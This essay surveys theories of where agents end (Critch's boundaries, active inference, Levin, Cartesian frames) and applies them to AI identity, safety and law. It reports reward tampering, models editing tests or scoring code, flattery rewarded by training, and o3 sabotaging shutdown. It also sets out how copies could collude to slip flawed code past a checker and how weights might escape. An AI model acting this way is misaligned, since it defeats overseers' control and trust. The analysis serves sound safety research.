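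Dalrymple explains that a ban on crossing boundaries is not enough, since an overzealous protector might stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. He thinks Critch's "boundary protocols", rules for when a crossing is permissible, would be strictly better than his own simpler approach if they worked. But he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics, and the call for the first workshop listed the definition of a protocol as an open question.

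The obvious protocol for crossing a boundary is consent. Critch's account of the paramecia is a starting point, because it allows a crossing that follows the other system's own decision rule. This gives the right answer for an adult who has understood an operation and asked for it. It doesn't help with an unconscious patient, whose rule isn't producing any decision about surgery, or with a frightened two-year-old, whose rule is to run away when a nurse approaches with a vaccine.

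We normally let parents decide for young children, within limits. A protocol could copy this by assigning each child a guardian, but it would also have to recognise when a guardian's decision was bad for the child. To build that in, the designers would again have to work out what is good for someone. Proponents have not published a protocol for such cases.

The cells of an embryo open and close their gap junctions in a pattern that builds a working body, and Critch thinks an abstract version of that pattern could show when people should let others change their preferences. The idea is interesting, but the tadpole experiments suggest that working it out will not be simple, since disrupting gap junctions reduced tumours when the simplest theory predicted more. An embryo's cells also give up much of their independence for the body, which makes them a worrying model for people living with powerful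 AI systems.

### Whose boundary comes first?

Boundaries can conflict even when everyone agrees where they are. The critic who raised the example of the abandoned economy also argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it violated his boundary. The compiler wondered whether the theory needed a rule to minimise total violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. The worry is reasonable, because an AI system with that rule might sedate ten innocent people to prevent eleven assaults. In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Nozick described the same choice between treating rights as limits on what anyone may do and treating violations as a quantity to reduce. Treating rights as limits would rule out the sedation, but it would also give the system no reason to stop the assaults.

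In a 2023 post quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Dalrymple suggests a middle position, a "night watchman" that can credibly threaten force but perhaps does nothing except defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. It would stop an assault without punishing the attacker afterwards. If it could stop the attacker only by injuring him, it would need a rule for whose boundary takes priority, which the post doesn't provide.

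Respecting boundaries is harder when they are nested. Critch and Lakin both count nations as systems with boundaries. If a government is killing its own citizens, rescuers can't protect them without crossing the national border. The concepts of infiltration and exfiltration don't determine whether the country's boundary or its citizens' boundaries should take priority.

People have to decide where other boundaries lie. The comment that raised the question of breath also asks when a baby acquires a boundary, and whether euthanasia always violates one. It suggests that where several boundaries are possible, as with property or the powers of a town, designers could adopt those that the law already protects. This would make a system easier to introduce, and courts already have procedures for many conflicts. But laws differ between countries, and some are unjust. Where the law treats a wife's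 earnings as her husband's property, the system would protect his claim to her wages.

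## Where does an AI system itself end, and why does that matter for safety?

Anyone who tells an AI system to respect people's boundaries has to know which system the instruction applies to. This is hard to settle for software, because a system may be able to affect things that look separate from it, such as the reward signal it receives.

### A reward that the agent can change

Sutton and Barto put the reward in the environment, and the can-collecting robot in their model has no action that changes how the environment calculates it. In a real machine, a computer program calculates the reward from sensor readings. The program and the sensors are physical parts of the world, so a capable agent might find a way to alter them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. It belongs to what Demski and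 Garrabrant call robust delegation.

Their running example is a small grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent can push the objects around, and at each step it earns

reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

In another version, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also describes, tiles in the grid store the value of a diamond (+1) and the value of a rock (−1). If the agent stands on one of these tiles, the value switches sign. The agent's action can now affect the reward in two ways:

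action → objects in the goal area → reward

action → stored values → reward.

The designer had only the upper route in mind. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and three rocks. An agent that delivers only the diamond earns 1 per step. An agent that switches the value of a rock to +1 and then delivers all four objects earns 4 per step, though the designer didn't want the rocks.

Everitt and colleagues use graphs like this one to find instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about as a means to reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from an action to the reward, as the stored values do here. The graph can therefore show that an agent has no reason to tamper with something, but not that tampering would increase the reward, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible.

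One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current values, even if those values might change later. The agent then gains nothing by switching the value of a rock, because the plan to deliver everything still scores 1 − 3 = −2. But an agent that expects its later self to follow different values may try to stop people from correcting a mistake in its current values, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. The remedy doesn't protect the sensors, since the agent could hold a picture of a diamond in front of a camera. Everitt and colleagues describe separate design principles for that problem, and argue that combining principles can remove the agent's reason for both kinds of tampering. Their analysis assumes that the agent pursues the objective its designers wrote down, so it doesn't cover a trained system that has learned some other goal.

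Moving the boundary doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues note that people often count the process that produces the reward as part of the agent, but the agent's actions can reach the stored values wherever we draw the boundary.

Animals can reach their own reward too. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode, and they forgot to eat and sleep. When Everitt and colleagues wrote, machines mostly could not tamper seriously with their reward, but language models have since come closer. When researchers gave models a programming task and access to the files that score it, some models changed the tests or the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

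Human feedback is harder to classify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and encouraged dangerous ideas, because training had rewarded answers that users liked. If the flattery only pleased people, the model was exploiting a badly chosen reward, which Everitt and colleagues don't count as tampering. If the flattery also changed what people would approve of later, and their approval was then used to train the model, it was closer to tampering.

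### Memory outside the agent

An agent's memory can also lie outside the boundary its designers draw, as when a person with a failing memory relies on a notebook. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea mathematically. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded page, she can be certain she previously saw it unfolded.

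Their theorem concerns any history, H, that contains at least two observations, including an artifact. There is always a history H′ with one observation fewer such that

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′).

Alice can leave "the page was unfolded" out of her record because the fold already implies it, and the shorter history predicts the next observation just as well. She can leave out more if the history contains several artifacts that point to different past observations.

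Martin and colleagues then tested whether artifacts reduce the memory that a learning agent needs. Their agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid and received a reward of 1 only for reaching it. Some agents were small neural networks. Others calculated the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels they saw, with 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action. The researchers ran each agent from thirty random initial settings, with and without something useful drawn on the grid, and looked for cases where a smaller agent with the drawing did at least as well as a larger one without it.

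An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path to the goal did better than one with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the environment replaced at most 48 weights per action. The 64-weight agent is a weak baseline, because weighted-sum agents without a path could not reach the goal with fewer than 256 weights. It is more impressive that they reached it reliably with a path.

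Other drawings also helped. The table shows how many comparisons gave statistically significant evidence that an agent was using the drawing in place of internal memory.

| What the agent could see | Weighted-sum agents | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A path slightly longer than the shortest | 3 | 2 |
| A path that approaches the goal, then veers off | 2 | 0 |
| A random path | 2 | 1 |
| Geometric landmarks | 1 | 2 |

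The agents can't simply have been following the paths, since a random path doesn't lead reliably to the goal and landmarks don't lead anywhere.

The researchers made these drawings, however, and the shortest path tells an agent where to go even if it has never been there, so it is more like a signpost than a memory. The last experiment is a better test, because each agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. Martin and colleagues used only weighted-sum agents here, since the neural networks couldn't learn the task. The evidence was significant for agents with 256 weights and weaker for those with 400. Weighted-sum agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the image, which complicates the measure of capacity. Some of the benefit may have come from making up for this smaller view rather than for limited memory.

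The numbers come from very small learners in a simple world and don't carry over to language models, but the assessment problem does. Someone who measures only a system's internal capacity, or tests it where it can't leave traces, may underestimate what it can do elsewhere. A language model with no memory of its previous conversations could still continue a plan for weeks if it can write to a file, and clearing the conversation would leave the plan intact. The agents in the last experiment used their trails without being told to, so it isn't enough to check whether designers meant a system to keep notes.

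### Which part is "the AI"?

If the file belongs to the AI system, the system is larger than the language model. People use "the AI" for at least five things when they talk about a deployed model:

| Candidate | What it includes | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers set by training, wherever they run | deleting every copy |
| Conversation | one exchange and the text it has built up | closing it for good |
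| Persona | a stable character with typical values and habits | removing the character from every model that can produce it |
| Scaffold | a model with its instructions, tools and notes | taking the set-up apart, or perhaps just erasing the notes |
| Group of copies | all the instances working together | stopping them all, or perhaps just cutting their communication |

An AI system's persona can be separated from its weights. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The Pando Problem* (2025) that the weights behind the helpful character Claude could also support a sneaky one, which he calls Fraud. He thinks further training could likely reproduce a character fairly well in a different model. Copying the weights might therefore not preserve a persona, and deleting them might not remove it.

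Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, choose the scaffold. They define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay nearly constant:

attribute a belongs to the identity if the distance between a at time t and a at time t′ is at most ε, for all times considered.

They propose measuring how far such a system stays recognisable across repeated starts, remembers earlier steps, answers reworded questions consistently, keeps its goals between sessions, and recovers from disturbances. To test memory, for instance, a researcher might give the system the identification number 2934 and ask for it three steps later. In their early experiments, the systems' descriptions of themselves moved further from the original instructions as conversations went on.

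The definition is exact, but the researcher still has to make hard choices about the attributes, the period and the permitted distance. A model that has lost the number but can look it up passes the memory test only if the notes count as part of the system. A system could also keep describing itself in the same words while its goals changed, so a stable self-description is weak evidence of a stable agent.

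### What is it that schemes?

AI safety researchers worry that a system might scheme, preserve its goals or escape from its data centre. Kulveit points out that each of these worries implies that there is something that schemes, has the goals or escapes. With people, we rarely have to ask what that something is. If you hear that a climber reached the summit of Everest, you don't ask whether the climber's body, mind or motivation got there, because they all went together.

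He compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system. Whether to count Pando as many trees or one organism depends on the purpose, since the trunks share roots and genes but you can cut one down without felling the others.

Kulveit thinks that assuming an AI system is a humanlike individual leads to two opposite mistakes. Researchers may credit a model with more stable goals than it has, and treat its behaviour in one artificial dilemma as evidence of its character. They may also overlook cooperation between systems that never communicate but have similar training and expect each other to act alike. Some safety plans set AI systems against each other, for example by having one check another's work. He compares this to making your left hand fence against your right with toothpicks, where a real fight is difficult because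 each hand's controller knows too much about the other hand.

The case for cooperation is still largely speculative. Kulveit supports it partly with stories that he asked ChatGPT to write, including one in which AI assistants in separate laboratories all nudge researchers in the same direction. The stories show that a model can describe such a plan when asked, but not that it can carry one out. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the stories, is to ask whether a conclusion about safety would still hold under a different view of what the individual is, or under the view that there is no stable individual.

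Arbel and colleagues show why what a safety measure achieves can depend on where an AI system ends. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because a model that expects to be shut down might try to prevent the shutdown. The promise could reassure an agent that consists of the weights, but it would offer little to one that consists of a single conversation and whose goals disappear when the conversation ends. Likewise, if a model copies its weights to an outside server, whether the original agent has escaped depends on what it needs besides weights. Without the original's notes and tools, the copy might be a different agent.

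Some goals also refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. If an AI system's goal is for the user to get help, it may not matter which copy helps, but if its goal is to be the one that helps, a copy's success doesn't count. An outside observer may see no difference between these goals until somebody offers to replace the system with a copy.

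Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the researchers replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down". Models that already resisted did so more when the instructions told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. Another possible explanation is that the new wording evoked stories about machines that fight for survival, which would change the models' behaviour regardless of what they treat as themselves.

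Recording harm still does not require identifying the agent first, because sabotage is dangerous whether a conversation or a set of weights is responsible. Identifying the agent matters more for predicting where the same behaviour will occur next or deciding what to switch off.

### Changing the identity in the instructions

Researchers can tell a model what it is and see what changes, rather than deciding what it is themselves. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) did this by describing an identity in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. For example, one description identified the model with its weights and another with its character.

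In one experiment, a range of models rated how much they would like to switch to each of seven identity descriptions, on a five-point scale. A version of the weights identity with contradictory statements added scored well below all the others, and several models gave it the lowest possible score. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict text builds an internal model of whoever is producing the text, and that this is easier if the identity makes sense.

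Most importantly for safety, they report that changing a model's stated identity could alter its harmful behaviour about as much as changing its goal. If so, a safety test that tries many goals but only one identity leaves out a factor of similar importance. A possible reason is that the identity determines what counts as a threat. Replacing the weights threatens a system that identifies with them, but not necessarily one that identifies with a character that the new weights will also produce.

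A follow-up experiment examined contradictory identities more closely, using six descriptions that identified the model with its weights, the current conversation, all its running copies, its character, a line of successive versions, or a pattern of relationships and commitments. Each description had a coherent and a contradictory version. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6) rated different selections of these versions in 4,200 trials. On average, each coherent version scored higher than its contradictory counterpart, although the two never appeared together.

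The result changed when a contradictory description was already in the system prompt. Averaged over the five models, it then received the highest score in 36 of 48 combinations of identity and alternatives, and the second-highest in the other 12. Most of this effect came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which always preferred the identity they already had. The newer Claude model usually noticed the contradictions, but sometimes excused those in its own description as productive, which it did not do for the alternatives.

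This makes the models' preferences poor evidence of what the models are. If a few sentences can make a model favour an identity that contradicts itself, its ratings may mostly reflect a habit of following instructions. The same doubt applies to harmful behaviour, since a system prompt that changes the stated identity may also suggest a role to play. The experiments help predict how a model will act under particular instructions, but they don't show whether it would have the same identity without those instructions, or whether training could give it a lasting one.

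### One function, many copies

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, gives a different answer for copies. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the function it computes, everywhere that function runs. All copies that run the same function are then one decision-maker, even if they are on different continents and exchange no messages.

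In the game where two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect, a copy that follows this theory compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice. It gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

The same reasoning could help copies evade oversight. If one copy writes code and another checks it, and their shared function has a goal that their operators don't have, the function could follow the policy "insert a flaw when writing, and approve it when checking". The copies wouldn't need to signal each other, so an operator who watched only for messages would find nothing. A checker with different training might therefore be safer, whether or not present models follow functional decision theory.

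Critch compares this theory with his own in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, and replies that it moves the boundary into the space of algorithms. The decision-maker is now a function instead of a region of the physical world, but a boundary still separates that function from everything else. Garrabrant's frames can represent such a boundary.

Separating a program from its input isn't easy in practice. Two conversations with the same language model use the same weights but different text. If the text is an input, the conversations run one function on two inputs and count as one decision-maker, but if it is part of the program, they run two functions. This choice is very similar to the choice between agent and environment, so functional decision theory still faces the problem of where the agent ends. Models with slightly different weights raise a further problem, because they might give the same answer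 in almost every case without computing exactly the same function.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on many OpenAI agents that were coordinating with each other. An assessor in such a case has to decide whether to judge each agent or the whole group.

### Counting agents in law

Courts may also have to decide where an AI system ends. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets a future version of Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small models no longer exist, and no company or system accepts responsibility for the copy that approved the connection. The eighteen Claudes might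 be one agent, eighteen agents, or parts of a larger agent that includes the other models.

Arbel and colleagues divide the legal problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity groups AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give them a reason to behave well.

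They argue that thin identity isn't enough because an owner can take reasonable care and still fail to foresee what an AI will do. If a shop worker attacks someone, a court can punish the worker as well as the employer, and the worker is often in the best position to prevent the attack. They think a penalty could influence an AI in a similar way, provided the penalty makes the AI's goal harder to achieve. This doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

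The penalty has to reach the right agent, though. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, one can accept the punishment while the other keeps the profits, so the law needs to treat them as one. The twins' bodies are the same in both cases, and only their goals differ.

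AI systems are hard to count. Copies can hold different parts of the original's memory, and an agent can keep running while its owners replace its weights and instructions one by one. Two systems can also behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet reliably read those goals from the weights. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a model evades human control, but Arbel and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when one system has millions of instances.

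Their solution is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it and put their names on a public record, but AIs would run it. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Only actions that carried its secure digital certificate would count as its own, so investigators could trace each one to an owner.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop over time. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so the AIs managing an A-corp would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would lose their assets and eventually disappear. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, and the threat of damages would give it a reason to obey the law.

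This cleverly avoids deciding in advance whether weights, conversations or groups are the real agents. But an A-corp's managers would still have to work out which other AIs shared their goals. Competition might remove managers that judged badly, though perhaps only after they had harmed other people. It would also reward any A-corp that made money illegally without getting caught. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. A fine deters an AI only if it cares what happens to the A-corp afterwards. An AI whose goals end with the current conversation might spend all the A-corp's money before the case reaches court.

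## Where do the accounts disagree, and can they be combined?

The accounts often disagree about how many agents a system contains. A court could settle that question for an AI system by creating and registering a legal entity, but biologists can't settle it for a cell this way. Three cases show where the accounts differ: a cell whose open gap junctions connect it to its neighbours, a person with a failing memory who relies on a notebook, and two copies of one program that run on separate computers and exchange no messages. Most of the verdicts below apply an account's criterion to a case its proponents don't discuss.

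| | Coupled cell | Person with notebook | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active inference** | has a blanket inside the tissue's, if its blanket includes the junctions | with or without the notebook | two |
| **Embedded agency, with Cartesian frames** | cell or tissue, depending on the frame | with or without the notebook, but stronger with it | one or two, depending on the frame |
| **Levin's account** | part of a larger self, as far as it serves the tissue's goals | probably includes the notebook | two, unless they work together |
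| **Critch's definition** | a leaky system, unless its boundary includes the junctions | with or without the notebook | two bodies, but sometimes one decision-maker |

A cell coupled to others by gap junctions has a Markov blanket only if the blanket includes whatever passes through the junctions, and the tissue has another blanket further out. A single cell can't ensure that a large wound closes, but the tissue might be able to, so the tissue has more control in its Cartesian frame than the cell has in its own. For Levin, the cell belongs to the tissue to the extent that it helps correct errors in the tissue's shape. Critch would count ions that bypass the cell's receptors as infiltration, unless the junctions are part of the cell's passive boundary.

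Friston's rules allow a blanket around the person alone or around the person and the notebook. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) treats it as normal for technology to move the boundary, and considers where the boundary lies especially relevant when AI assistants take over tasks from people. In a Cartesian frame, an accurate notebook works like the phone that forecast the weather. It gives the larger agent the option, which the person alone lacks, of going to the right house whatever the address is. Levin's criterion probably includes the notebook because the notebook extends the memory the person uses to pursue goals, although it corrects no errors by itself.

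In Critch's account, the choice affects what counts as an attack. Suppose a stranger changes an address in the notebook overnight. If the notebook is part of the person's viscera, the change is infiltration. If it is part of the environment, the false address enters later through the person's eyes, and infiltration is zero.

The two copies have separate blankets because nothing passes between them. Levin's account also makes them two selves, just as thermostats in different houses are separate systems even if both are set to 20 degrees. He would look for the kind of coordination seen in an experiment he describes, where interference randomises whether a region of an embryo develops as left or right. The side is random for each region, but all the cells in a region develop as the same side. Two copies of a program that each tossed a coin would often get different results, so the cells' agreement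 is evidence that they communicate, or at least respond to a common signal. Cartesian frames and Critch's boundaries can nonetheless treat the copies as one when only their shared program's choice matters.

### Real conflicts and different purposes

Some of these differences arise because the accounts look for different things. Friston looks for conditional independence, Critch for influence that bypasses the senses, and Levin for a shared goal. Garrabrant lets whoever describes the system choose the division. They could all be right about the same animal, even if they draw its boundary in different places.

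The statistical boundary and the visible edge can be far apart. In Pearson's simulated chemical spots, the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge accounted for about 38% of the linear dependence between inside and outside. In a test that also detected nonlinear dependence, conditioning on the flow made the apparent dependence stronger. A thick band around the edge works better as a statistical boundary, but diffusion produces such bands around any region, whether or not it contains a spot. Identifying the spots would therefore require another criterion. For living things, the goals in Levin's account could provide one.

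The real conflict over the number of boundaries is mainly with a theory outside these four. Levin and Friston both allow selves within selves, but integrated information theory, as Levin interprets it, does not, so they can't all be right about a cell in a body. The number can also change. According to *Collective intelligence*, the thousands of cells in an early embryo count as one embryo because they cooperate to build one body. If an experimenter scratches the sheet of cells, the islands between the scratches lose contact until the scratches heal, and each island forms its own embryo, a change that counting cells or genomes wouldn't reveal.

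The accounts also differ on whether a boundary must last. A program that answers one question and then stops can have a Cartesian frame, and even a blanket over paths, but it fails Critch's test because its decisions don't maintain its boundary. The difference is mostly one of purpose, since Critch is interested in systems that perpetuate themselves. Within active inference, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) cites a conjecture that in large enough nonlinear systems, a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states. If the conjecture is true, the two definitions might agree about an animal even though they disagree about two houses and the air between them.

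Whether something without goals can have a boundary depends largely on how "boundary" is defined. A rock can have a Markov blanket without being a self in Levin's sense. The accounts disagree about more than definitions only when someone concludes from the blanket that the rock is an agent.

A more important difference is that Friston, Levin and Critch describe systems from the outside, while researchers on embedded agency ask how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Suppose the two copies face the same yes-or-no question. An observer who has worked out the answer from the program and the question learns nothing about one copy from the other, so for this observer the copies' answers share 0 bits. A copy that is still deciding doesn't know its own answer, even if it has its source code. Learning its own answer would also tell it the other copy's, so if it considers yes and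 no equally likely, the two answers share 1 bit for this copy.

Neither the observer nor the copy is mistaken, because they are uncertain about different things. But an agent can't simply use an outside observer's Markov blanket in its own reasoning. A copy that did so would treat the other copy as independent and lose its reason to cooperate.

Several pairs of accounts are compatible. A researcher could use Friston's blankets to find candidate boundaries and Levin's goals to choose the ones that matter for a particular question. Levin expects more than one definition of a cognitive agent to be useful. Critch and Friston could both be right about where a cell ends, though they disagree about why it persists. Cartesian frames are compatible with all three accounts because using one doesn't imply that its division between agent and environment is the only correct one.

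Engineers who use active inference also choose where to divide the agent from its environment, and *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) points out that a robot then can't infer hidden states or plans that the design leaves out. Such a robot has the same limitation as the Cartesian agents that researchers on embedded agency criticise.

### Cells that infer their place

In *Knowing one's place* (2015), Friston, Levin and colleagues also combined their ideas in a simulation of how identical cells could build a body without a controller. They placed eight cells at the same point on a flat surface and gave each cell the same model of the finished body, which had a head, a trunk and a tail. The model specified eight places and the mixture of four chemical signals a cell should release at each, but not which cell belonged in which place.

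Each cell could sense chemicals, move and release signals. It predicted signals by averaging over the places where it might belong:

predicted signal = Σ over places of P(this is my place) × signal expected at that place.

If a cell assigned a 70% probability to belonging in the head, and only head cells released a certain signal, at strength 1, its target strength for that signal would be 0.7. Each cell changed its beliefs to reduce the gap between predicted and sensed signals, and it moved and released chemicals to make its predictions come true. The problem is circular because a cell needs signals from the others to find its place, but those signals are right only when the others have found theirs.

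The cells nevertheless spread out and began to take on their types by about the eighth of 32 steps. Free energy rose at first, because the cells spread out too quickly, and then fell. When the researchers stopped the simulation, there was still some confusion between trunk cells and both head and tail cells, but none between head and tail cells.

The researchers also cut a partly formed body in two after eight steps and duplicated the cells in each half. The half that would have become the tail regrew a head. The other half developed more slowly. The paper reports that it eventually reached the target too, but does not show the result. When the researchers made cells less sensitive to the signal from head cells, the head came out smaller.

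The combination explains more than its parts did. Levin's experiments suggest that tissues have target shapes, and the simulation shows how cells could reach one by acting on local signals. The soup in Friston's earlier simulation held together but had no target shape. However, the researchers wrote the whole body plan into every cell, so the new simulation doesn't explain where the plan comes from. They associate the plan with the cells' genes, which fits poorly with the flatworms that grew two heads after their gap junctions were blocked, since their genes hadn't changed. Friston and colleagues mention these worms and suggest that cells might learn part of the model as they grow.

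Each of the eight cells treated the other seven as part of its environment, and no cell's blanket moved or disappeared. The group's free energy was the sum of the cells' free energies. The cells could still form one self by Levin's criterion, because together they corrected errors in a shared body plan. A larger self therefore doesn't require its members to lose their boundaries.

### What happens when a gap junction opens?

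The simulated cells communicated only through chemicals, so they can't show what a gap junction does to a blanket. The earlier model of two coupled cells can, if each cell's voltage also fluctuates at random to the same extent. The correlation between the voltages is then

G / (g + G),

where G is the conductance of the junction and g is the leak through each cell's membrane. When the junction is closed, the voltages share no information. At G/g = 1 they correlate at 0.5 and share about 0.21 bits, and at G/g = 10 they correlate at 0.91 and share about 1.26 bits. The shared information rises smoothly, with no point at which two cells suddenly become one.

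Whether a blanket still separates the cells depends on how much detail the model includes. The current through the junction can't serve as the blanket, because it depends on the difference between the two cells' voltages. Anyone who knew the current and one voltage could calculate the other voltage. But a modeller could give the fluid inside the junction its own voltage, with the same random noise as the cells. The junction would then act like the middle bead between two end beads, and given its voltage at any moment, the two cells' voltages would be independent.

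Opening the gap junction can move a Markov blanket or remove it, depending on how the cells are described. In the detailed model, each cell's blanket moves because it gains a variable, while in the simpler model no blanket remains between the cells. In both models, the pair can still have a larger blanket around it.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) takes the nested view, in which whole cells also serve as the sensory, active or internal states of the organism. The paper adds that processes such as self-production generate the boundary that the Markov blanket describes. This partly answers the enactivists, because the blanket is no longer needed to explain how a cell makes its membrane.

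### Mother and fetus

Pregnancy is a difficult case for any account that assumes one boundary per body. In *The fetus/infant*, Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco (2026) model mother and fetus as two coupled agents, each with its own Markov blankets, and also as one larger agent that acts to keep their relationship stable. Everything that reaches the fetus passes through the mother's body. She has a full model of the world and a partial model of the child, whereas the fetus has only the beginnings of a model of itself and the world.

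One account combines active inference with attachment theory, the study of the bond between children and their caregivers. Attachment theory mostly describes how infants stay close to a caregiver after birth, and a Markov blanket by itself doesn't show why closeness matters. The combined account relates this period to the one before birth, when closeness is a condition of the fetus's existence and the fetus doesn't have to do anything to achieve it. After birth, the infant has to keep the caregiver close by crying, smiling and clinging.

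This is a useful way to think about birth, but it is still a proposal. Santaguida and colleagues acknowledge that the prenatal part is speculative and that there is no evidence of fully developed attachment models in the womb. The claim that the pair forms a larger agent also needs its own evidence, since two agents can help each other without forming a third. One test would be whether the pair corrects disturbances that neither member would correct for its own sake.

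The case also shows that sharing a blanket is different from nesting one inside another. If the placenta is a blanket between mother and fetus, the fetus is part of the mother's environment, but if the fetus's blanket lies inside hers, the fetus is part of her. Two cells with an open gap junction could likewise be neighbours that share a boundary or parts of one larger system. In the model of mother and fetus, the smaller blankets remain in either case.

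### A boundary that prediction can remove

Fields, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, which Levin co-wrote, start with an isolated system that contains both the agent and its environment. If the agent and environment are separable, each has a well-defined state of its own. If they are entangled, only the two together do. The degree of entanglement is

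S = −Σ |αᵢ|² log₂ |αᵢ|²,

where the joint state is a combination of paired states, one for each side, and αᵢ is the weight of pair i. With a single pair, S is 0 and the two sides are separable. With two equally weighted pairs, each |αᵢ|² is 1/2 and S is 1 bit.

When agent and environment interact only weakly, they stay nearly separable, and each interaction amounts to yes-or-no questions and answers. Fields and colleagues picture the boundary as an array of quantum bits that the two sides take turns writing and reading. They identify this array with the Markov blanket. The array belongs to neither side, and each side's actions are the other's sensations.

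A system is a "nontrivial" agent if it treats some of these bits differently from others, for instance by reading some, keeping memories in others, and using the rest only as a source of energy. The environment can't detect how the agent divides them up. This definition also changes the notebook case. Every lasting record has to be on the boundary, so a remembered address and a written one would have the same basic status.

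Fields and colleagues define agency so broadly that they treat it as the normal condition of physical systems. They say their framework supports a panpsychist view, on which agency and sentience come in degrees throughout nature. In their view, people differ from rocks in how interesting their choices are. This definition conflicts with the enactivists' requirement of self-production and with Kenton and colleagues' test, which excludes an ordinary thermostat.

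In the quantum theory, an agent could predict its environment perfectly only by reproducing the quantum state that determines what the environment does next. The no-cloning theorem, which says that an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly, rules this out while agent and environment are separable. Perfect prediction would therefore require entanglement, and the agent would no longer be distinct from its environment. Fields and colleagues compare this to an atom absorbing a photon. In the classical theory, however, a perfect predictor can remain separate because it occupies a different place from its environment.

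This resembles Lakin's worry about a system that could simulate a person's brain. But a brain scan wouldn't remove the boundary in the quantum sense, because a finite record leaves out some of the quantum information. An open gap junction would remove a boundary in this sense only if it entangled the cells. The cells' shared voltage isn't evidence of entanglement, since ordinary electrical coupling explains it. Fields and colleagues predict that interacting organisms will show signs of entanglement, but they acknowledge that nobody has conclusively demonstrated it.

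### What is missing from the combinations

Fields and colleagues, like researchers on embedded agency, treat the agent and its environment as parts of one system that obeys one set of laws. But they assume agents have free choice, meaning that past events which could have influenced an agent don't fully determine what it does. Researchers on embedded agency want to explain how an agent can choose sensibly when its program already determines its action. The agent in the five-and-ten problem needs to work out what would happen if it took the ten dollars, and it can't do that by assuming it is free to take them.

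None of these combinations gives an agent a way to reason about its own source code or a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues come closer to combining the accounts by working out when a history of actions and percepts is a Markov blanket between two programs, but they don't connect this to how cells or organisms form boundaries.

A fuller combination could define Markov blankets by the agent's own uncertainty, including uncertainty about what its program will do. Two copies facing the same question would then count as linked. But the link would disappear from this measure once one copy had worked out its answer, because the two answers would no longer share any uncertainty. The theory would need another way to represent that both copies still run the same program.
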